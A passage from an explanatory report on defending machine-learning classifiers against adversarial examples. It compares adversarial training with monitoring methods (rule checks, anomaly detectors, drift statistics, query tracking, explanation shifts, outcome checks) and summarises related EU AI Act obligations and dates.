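A low attack rate in the past is not enough to decide whether to harden a model, because attackers respond to weakness. Suppose a standard model receives 1,500 attacks per million honest inputs, all of them succeed, and each does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. With the ResNet-18 figures, hardening would stop about 750 attacks, equivalent to 75,000 ordinary errors, but would add 117,200 errors. But if two-thirds of the attackers give up because attacks succeed less often, only 500 attacks remain and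 about 250 succeed. Hardening then prevents 1,250 successful attacks, equivalent to 125,000 ordinary errors, which is more than the number it adds.

The rate can also rise suddenly. Outsiders can sometimes see the deployed model, as with Magika, whose published version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. Intrusion-detection researchers often argue that gradient attacks are impractical because outsiders lack this access. IBM also reports that AI tools have lowered the cost and difficulty of sophisticated attacks. Its evidence mostly concerns deepfakes and malicious software, so applying it to adversarial examples is a plausible extrapolation.

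Recorded rates may also be too low. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, point out that companies have no practical standard for reporting AI security incidents. A successful evasion also looks much like an ordinary mistake, as the doubts about the autonomous-vehicle cases show. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

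The other main argument is that attacks could do severe harm, which is why Pustozerova and colleagues recommend acting before they become common. If a successful attack does a million times as much damage as an ordinary error, one attack in about four million inputs is enough to justify hardening the ResNet-18. No existing data could show whether the true rate is higher or lower. And a company that a single attack could bankrupt cannot rely on losses averaging out over many years.

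But the threshold depends on how much worse an attack is than an ordinary error, not on how bad an attack is by itself. A car that fails to recognise a stop sign is equally dangerous whether an attacker altered the sign or the classifier made an ordinary mistake. Because the harm is about equal, the ResNet-18 figures imply that hardening is worthwhile only if at least 19% of signs are under attack. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a more robust classifier is an improvement if it is worse at reading unaltered signs. They add that an attacker could knock the sign over, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. In fraud or malware detection, severity is a stronger argument for hardening because the attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage. Even there, an operator who cannot tolerate a single successful attack should not depend on a hardened model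 that still fails half the time.

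## What can monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Monitoring means watching a deployed model's inputs, queries, outputs and outcomes for signs of attack, and responding to them. It is good at catching records that could not exist in reality and attackers who need many attempts. A single plausible adversarial example is much harder to catch. Detectors designed for this have good reported results, but mostly from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade them.

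### The case for monitoring

One reason to rely more on monitoring is that many attacks still work against hardened models. Waseda and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies half of all attacked images. Two of Simonetto and colleagues' adversarially trained networks still missed 43–44% of phishing addresses under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults. Ten-step PGD reduced its AUC, which measures how well it ranks borrowers by risk, from 0.735 to 0.658. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack only to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss, although Baviskar calls the recovery substantial.

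Hardening also protects mainly against the attacks used in training, as tests of Magika, Google's file classifier, showed. It lowers accuracy for honest users whether or not anyone attacks. The ResNet-18 loses almost 12 points of clean accuracy. The loss was smaller, at 2–4% of clean accuracy, when Rajhans and Khawarev trained small networks for phishing and network traffic on mild FGSM examples.

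A monitor leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the standard ResNet-18 keeps its 94.17% clean accuracy. The operator can also adjust or switch off a monitor without retraining anything. This is the argument for keeping the accurate model and putting effort into catching attacks.

Monitoring leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it can still harm honest users. If the operator blocks every input that the monitor flags, honest inputs flagged by mistake are rejected. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, therefore counts a rejected honest input as an error, just like a wrong label. By that standard, a monitor that blocks 12% of honest inputs reduces accuracy about as much as hardening the ResNet-18 does. The argument for monitoring also depends on monitors catching the attacks that hardened models miss, and how well they do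 this varies with the kind of monitor.

### Rules that reject impossible records

The simplest monitor checks whether a record could exist. In the setting Simonetto and colleagues describe, the system quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection instead of a prediction. One such rule, from Dyrmishi and colleagues, is that total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. They report that automated checks or experts can often spot violations easily.

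Someone has to write the rules, and the amount of work varies by dataset. Simonetto and colleagues list 9 rules for 28 fields in their credit data, 14 for 63 fields in the phishing data and 360 for 756 fields in the botnet data. Checking the rules takes little computation, and legitimate records should rarely break them unless the data contain mistakes.

The tests on tabular data showed that rules of this kind can completely stop careless attacks, but not attacks designed to respect them. The rules can still limit what a careful attacker achieves. When Silva and colleagues repaired the impossible records that one attack produced, the damage fell by about half.

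These checks are most useful when the attacker supplies the finished record. If an applicant overstates his income and the bank calculates the debt-to-income ratio itself, the false record will still be consistent and the checks will miss it. A bank can add softer checks, such as whether the income fits the stated job, but those will also flag honest applicants with unusual circumstances.

Such rules have little to check in photographs, because any combination of brightness values is a valid image. The test for hidden pictures in resized images, described earlier, is an exception.

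### Detectors for single inputs

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags those that look different. Many detectors apply a standard statistical test to the values inside the neural network. The operator has to supply ordinary inputs for the detector to learn from and choose a threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary inputs.

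Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors for images. One reportedly missed at most 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and at most 5% on MNIST, while wrongly flagging up to 20% of clean images on each. The MNIST result is hard to believe, because the attacks could change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore replace a 4 with a real 9, which a detector should not flag.

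Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of them and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 attacks and flags 1% of 999,900 honest inputs, which is 9,999. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real:

| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are attacks |
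|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 81% | 20% | 81 | 199,980 | 0.04% |

The last row uses the CIFAR-10 detector's reported figures. If the operator blocked everything the detector flagged, honest users would be worse off than with the hardened ResNet-18. NIST notes in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks that anomaly detection in general needs very low rates of both misses and false alarms.

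The detector in the first row still compares well with hardening. It raises about 105 false alarms for each attack it catches. At the same attack rate, the hardened ResNet-18 would stop about 50 attacks and add 117,200 errors, or more than 2,300 errors for each attack stopped. A false alarm that a person clears in a few minutes also usually does less harm than a wrong answer. But the detector's 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate are assumptions, whereas the hardened model's figures come from an experiment.

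### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, the best detector can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as the best classifier can, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "rejected". It is robust on a photograph if it labels the unaltered photograph correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, gives either the correct label or a rejection. Take a detector with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that is robust at 4 levels:

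1. Run the detector on the image received. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat by up to 4 levels. The search always finds an image within 4 levels of the altered one that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is one such image. The image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

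This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but high robust accuracy is harder to achieve on new images. Tramèr concludes that a claim of robust detection at 8/255 deserves the same scepticism as a claim of equally robust classification at 4/255.

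He compared the published detectors with the best classifiers of 2021 on this basis. These are some of the results:

| Dataset and detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy, counting rejections as successes | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
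| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though in a few cases only by 2 to 7 points. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the misses, false alarms and ordinary errors from 100%, which may understate the claims. He thinks the claims are more likely to be wrong than to reflect an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, mainly because most of the detectors' designers had tested only against fixed attacks. Attackers who know how a detector works have often defeated it.

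The same sum can test the detector assumed above, which misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of honest inputs. Combined with a standard ResNet-18 that misclassifies 5.83% of ordinary inputs, it would give at least 88% robust accuracy. If the detector's perturbation budget is 8/255, this implies that a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reaches 79%, but classifiers have improved since, so 88% may now be achievable. If the detector's budget is 16/255, the implied classifier has 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, where Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has 75%.

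The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at 8/255 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at 16/255. The detector rejects any image within 8/255 of one that the classifier labels differently, so it also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. A detector built from Wu and colleagues' transformer would label only about 75% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.76% for the transformer itself.

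Certified results, which come with mathematical guarantees, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also applies to detectors, as Tramèr derives from a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues. In the theorem's artificial problem, altered positive examples look exactly like the 5% of unaltered negatives whose most reliable feature points to the wrong class. A detector that flags the altered examples therefore flags those negatives too, and its clean accuracy falls to about 95%, the same as a robust classifier's. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's perturbation budget as half the classifier's, but the proof shows it is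 twice.)

The theorem applies to detectors that judge each input by itself, against attackers whose budget is a distance in the mathematical sense. It does not cover stickers and other patches, whose size is not such a distance. It also does not cover monitors that use information from outside the input, such as a customer's earlier queries or whether he later repaid the loan. These monitors have an advantage over a classifier because they use information that the classifier doesn't have.

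### Drift in the inputs

A drift statistic compares recent inputs as a group with those from an earlier period. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, the analyst divides a feature into bands and finds the share of inputs in each band, pₖ in the earlier period and qₖ now:

PSI = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) · ln(pₖ / qₖ).

The index is zero if the shares are the same and rises as they move apart. Suppose that 50% of applicants used to report a low income, 40% a middle one and 10% a high one, and that the shares are now 40%, 45% and 15%. The three terms are 0.022, 0.006 and 0.020, so the PSI is 0.048. The analyst can set the alarm level by measuring how much the index varies across ordinary months.

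Calculating the population stability index (PSI) requires no labels and no knowledge of the attack, but it can't reveal a few attacks among many inputs. If a million applicants are split evenly across ten income bands and 100 of them move themselves from one band to another, the PSI is about 0.0000002. Random variation alone produces about 0.000009, 45 times as much. If 20,000 applicants do the same, perhaps because they read on a website which answers help, the PSI is about 0.008, which is 900 times the random level.

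Baviskar used PSI and two similar measures to compare a clean test set of credit data with an attacked one, and reports a more than trivial difference but gives no figures. A live system would receive mostly clean records, so the shift would be much harder to detect.

A high PSI alone is also not evidence of an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes of unexpected model behaviour from natural ones, such as a change in the population the inputs come from. A recession or a new advertising campaign can move the index as much as fraud can. The alert is still useful because the model may be less accurate on the new population, but somebody has to find the cause.

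### Repeated queries

Attackers who can't see inside a model often have to query it many times, so an operator can look for long series of similar queries. To do this, the operator has to store recent inputs, measure how similar they are and recognise which ones belong to the same series.

The number of queries an attack uses varies widely. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, Square Attack used 150 queries per record, while ZOO used 980 at each budget on the phishing data. The best human teams in the phishing contest described earlier needed hundreds. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention detection systems and query limits among the obstacles to such attacks, but give no detection rates.

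An attack that takes many queries is easier to catch than a single adversarial input. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each query, the chance that it misses all of 100 queries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

But an honest customer may also send 100 queries. With a false alarm rate of 1% per query, that customer has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Counting each customer's flags and raising an alert only at the fifth works better. This catches 97.6% of the 100-query campaigns and wrongly reports 0.3% of honest customers who send as many queries.

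All these figures depend on detections being independent, which is unlikely for similar queries. Suppose instead that the monitor always detects one kind of attack in ten and never detects the rest. Its average detection rate is still 10%, but a campaign that uses only one kind of attack also has just a 10% chance of being caught, however many queries it makes, because the monitor detects either all of them or none.

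Some attackers need hardly any queries to the real system, because they can develop the adversarial example on a substitute model, or on a published copy as with Magika, and send only the finished version. The operator then has one chance to catch it, and the 10% monitor would miss it nine times out of ten.

### Shifts in explanations

Analysts often use SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into positive or negative contributions from each input feature. For example, it might attribute a loan application's bad score mainly to existing debt. If an attack changes which features seem to matter, unusual explanations could serve as a warning.

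Baviskar reports that SHAP explanations often shift before AUC falls much, and suggests using these shifts as an early warning. The experiment compared the explanation for each clean record with that for its attacked copy, using FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.05 standard deviations. A language model also scored how plausible and stable the explanations were, and Baviskar says this score often fell early too. But the paper includes no numbers for the shifts in explanations or the drops in score. AUC had already fallen from 0.735 to about 0.712 at the smallest budget tested, 0.01, so the claim that explanations shift first is unproven.

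Rajhans and Khawarev's index of explanation stability runs from 0 to 1 and is low if explanations shift early as the attack budget grows. Under the ZOO attack, the index was between 0.06 and 0.16 for XGBoost on four security datasets, and between 0.14 and 0.29 for random forests. On the phishing data, ZOO reduced XGBoost's accuracy by only about 0.1 points, but the explanations shifted early. A monitor that tracks explanations might therefore detect a failed attack before the attacker finds one that works.

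The index measures how soon explanations shift, but not how far, and it varies between runs. On one dataset, the average gap between the two kinds of model was 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

This is hard to use in a live system because the operator receives only the altered record and has no clean copy to compare it with. The operator could instead compare the record's explanation with those of similar past records, but that is an anomaly detector for single inputs, so Tramèr's theorem applies to it too.

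False alarms may also be common. Rajhans and Khawarev explain that ZOO's changes to XGBoost's inputs are little more than random noise. If random noise shifts explanations this much, ordinary differences between legitimate records may shift them too. Neither study measured a false alarm rate.

### Later outcomes

The most reliable evidence of a successful attack often comes later, when a borrower defaults or a customer disputes a payment. An attacker who falsifies a loan application still can't make an unpaid loan look repaid. To use this evidence, the operator has to keep the inputs and predictions and match them with the outcomes.

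Overall accuracy is too crude a measure to detect a small number of successful attacks. If 100 of a million inputs are successful attacks, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, while random variation for a model with 94% accuracy is about 0.02 points. Measuring smaller groups separately reveals more. Suppose one in five borrowers normally defaults, and all 100 attacks were false loan applications from a broker who submitted 1,000 applications. If all 100 loans default, the broker's default rate rises from 20% to 28%, an increase of about six times the random variation.

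Some operators never find out whether their model's predictions were right. The operator of a photo classifier, for example, would have to pay people to label a sample of the inputs. If a million inputs included 100 attacks, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one attack on average.

The bank also never learns whether applicants it turned away as suspicious would have repaid, so it can't count its false alarms unless it investigates some of these cases or approves a few as a test.

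The main weakness of outcome checks is delay. If an attacker obtains 100 loans a month and the first defaults appear after six months, the bank has made 600 of these loans by then. Malware may do all its harm within minutes. Outcome checks can stop an attack from continuing and show which other monitors failed, but they cannot protect the first victims.

### After an alert

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on its alerts. The least drastic response is to hold the input for human review. A reviewer can see at once that a photograph labelled "gibbon" shows a panda, but needs outside evidence, such as a payslip or a call to the employer, to detect a lie in a loan application.

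At five minutes per alert, reviewing the output of the detector with 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones takes 841 hours. If the million inputs arrive in a month, that is full-time work for about five people. A bank can reduce the load by reviewing only flagged applications that the model would approve, since an attacker gains nothing from a rejection.

Security analysts use SHAP explanations to decide which alerts matter, but Rajhans and Khawarev warn that an attack may direct analysts to the wrong features even when the model still predicts the correct label.

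Blocking is faster and suits cases where a delay would be dangerous, but each false alarm turns away an honest user. Blocking makes most sense for impossible records and for accounts with many flags, where false alarms should be rare.

If many attacks are getting through, the operator can roll back to an earlier version of the model. This helps if a recent update introduced the weakness. But adversarial examples for one model often fool related ones, so the earlier version may fail on the same inputs.

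Retraining on attacks that reviewers have confirmed and labelled is a form of adversarial training that uses real attacks instead of simulated ones. It can lower clean accuracy in the same way, and it may not protect against a different attack method. The operator also has to choose the examples carefully. NIST describes poisoning attacks, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training data, and a system that automatically retrains on whatever it receives makes these attacks easy.

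### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

NIST's taxonomy supports caution about every defence. Modern cryptography often relies on methods with formal security proofs, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. NIST therefore describes most protective measures as empirical and limited. Organisations adopt them because they seem to work, but new attacks may defeat them. The Lipschitz certificates described earlier prove something narrower, that no small change to a particular input alters the prediction.

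The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and biometric identification. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The Act thus treats monitoring as part of the protection and does not prescribe adversarial training or any other method. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

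Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If hardening a model lowers its clean accuracy by several points, the provider must therefore declare the lower figure.

Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. It is closest to the outcome checks described above, and the article does not require providers to screen each input for attacks.

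These duties start at different times. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed some of them when it came into force on 27 July 2026:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 72 (monitoring after sale) | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Article 15, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
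| Article 15, for the regulated products covered by Annex I | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the monitoring duty in Article 72 formally applies but the robustness duty does not. Under *Article 113*, Article 72 follows the Act's general start date. The monitoring duty probably has little practical effect for now, because the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with, and most of the rules that define a high-risk system, have been postponed.

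Many existing systems may avoid the duties for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.
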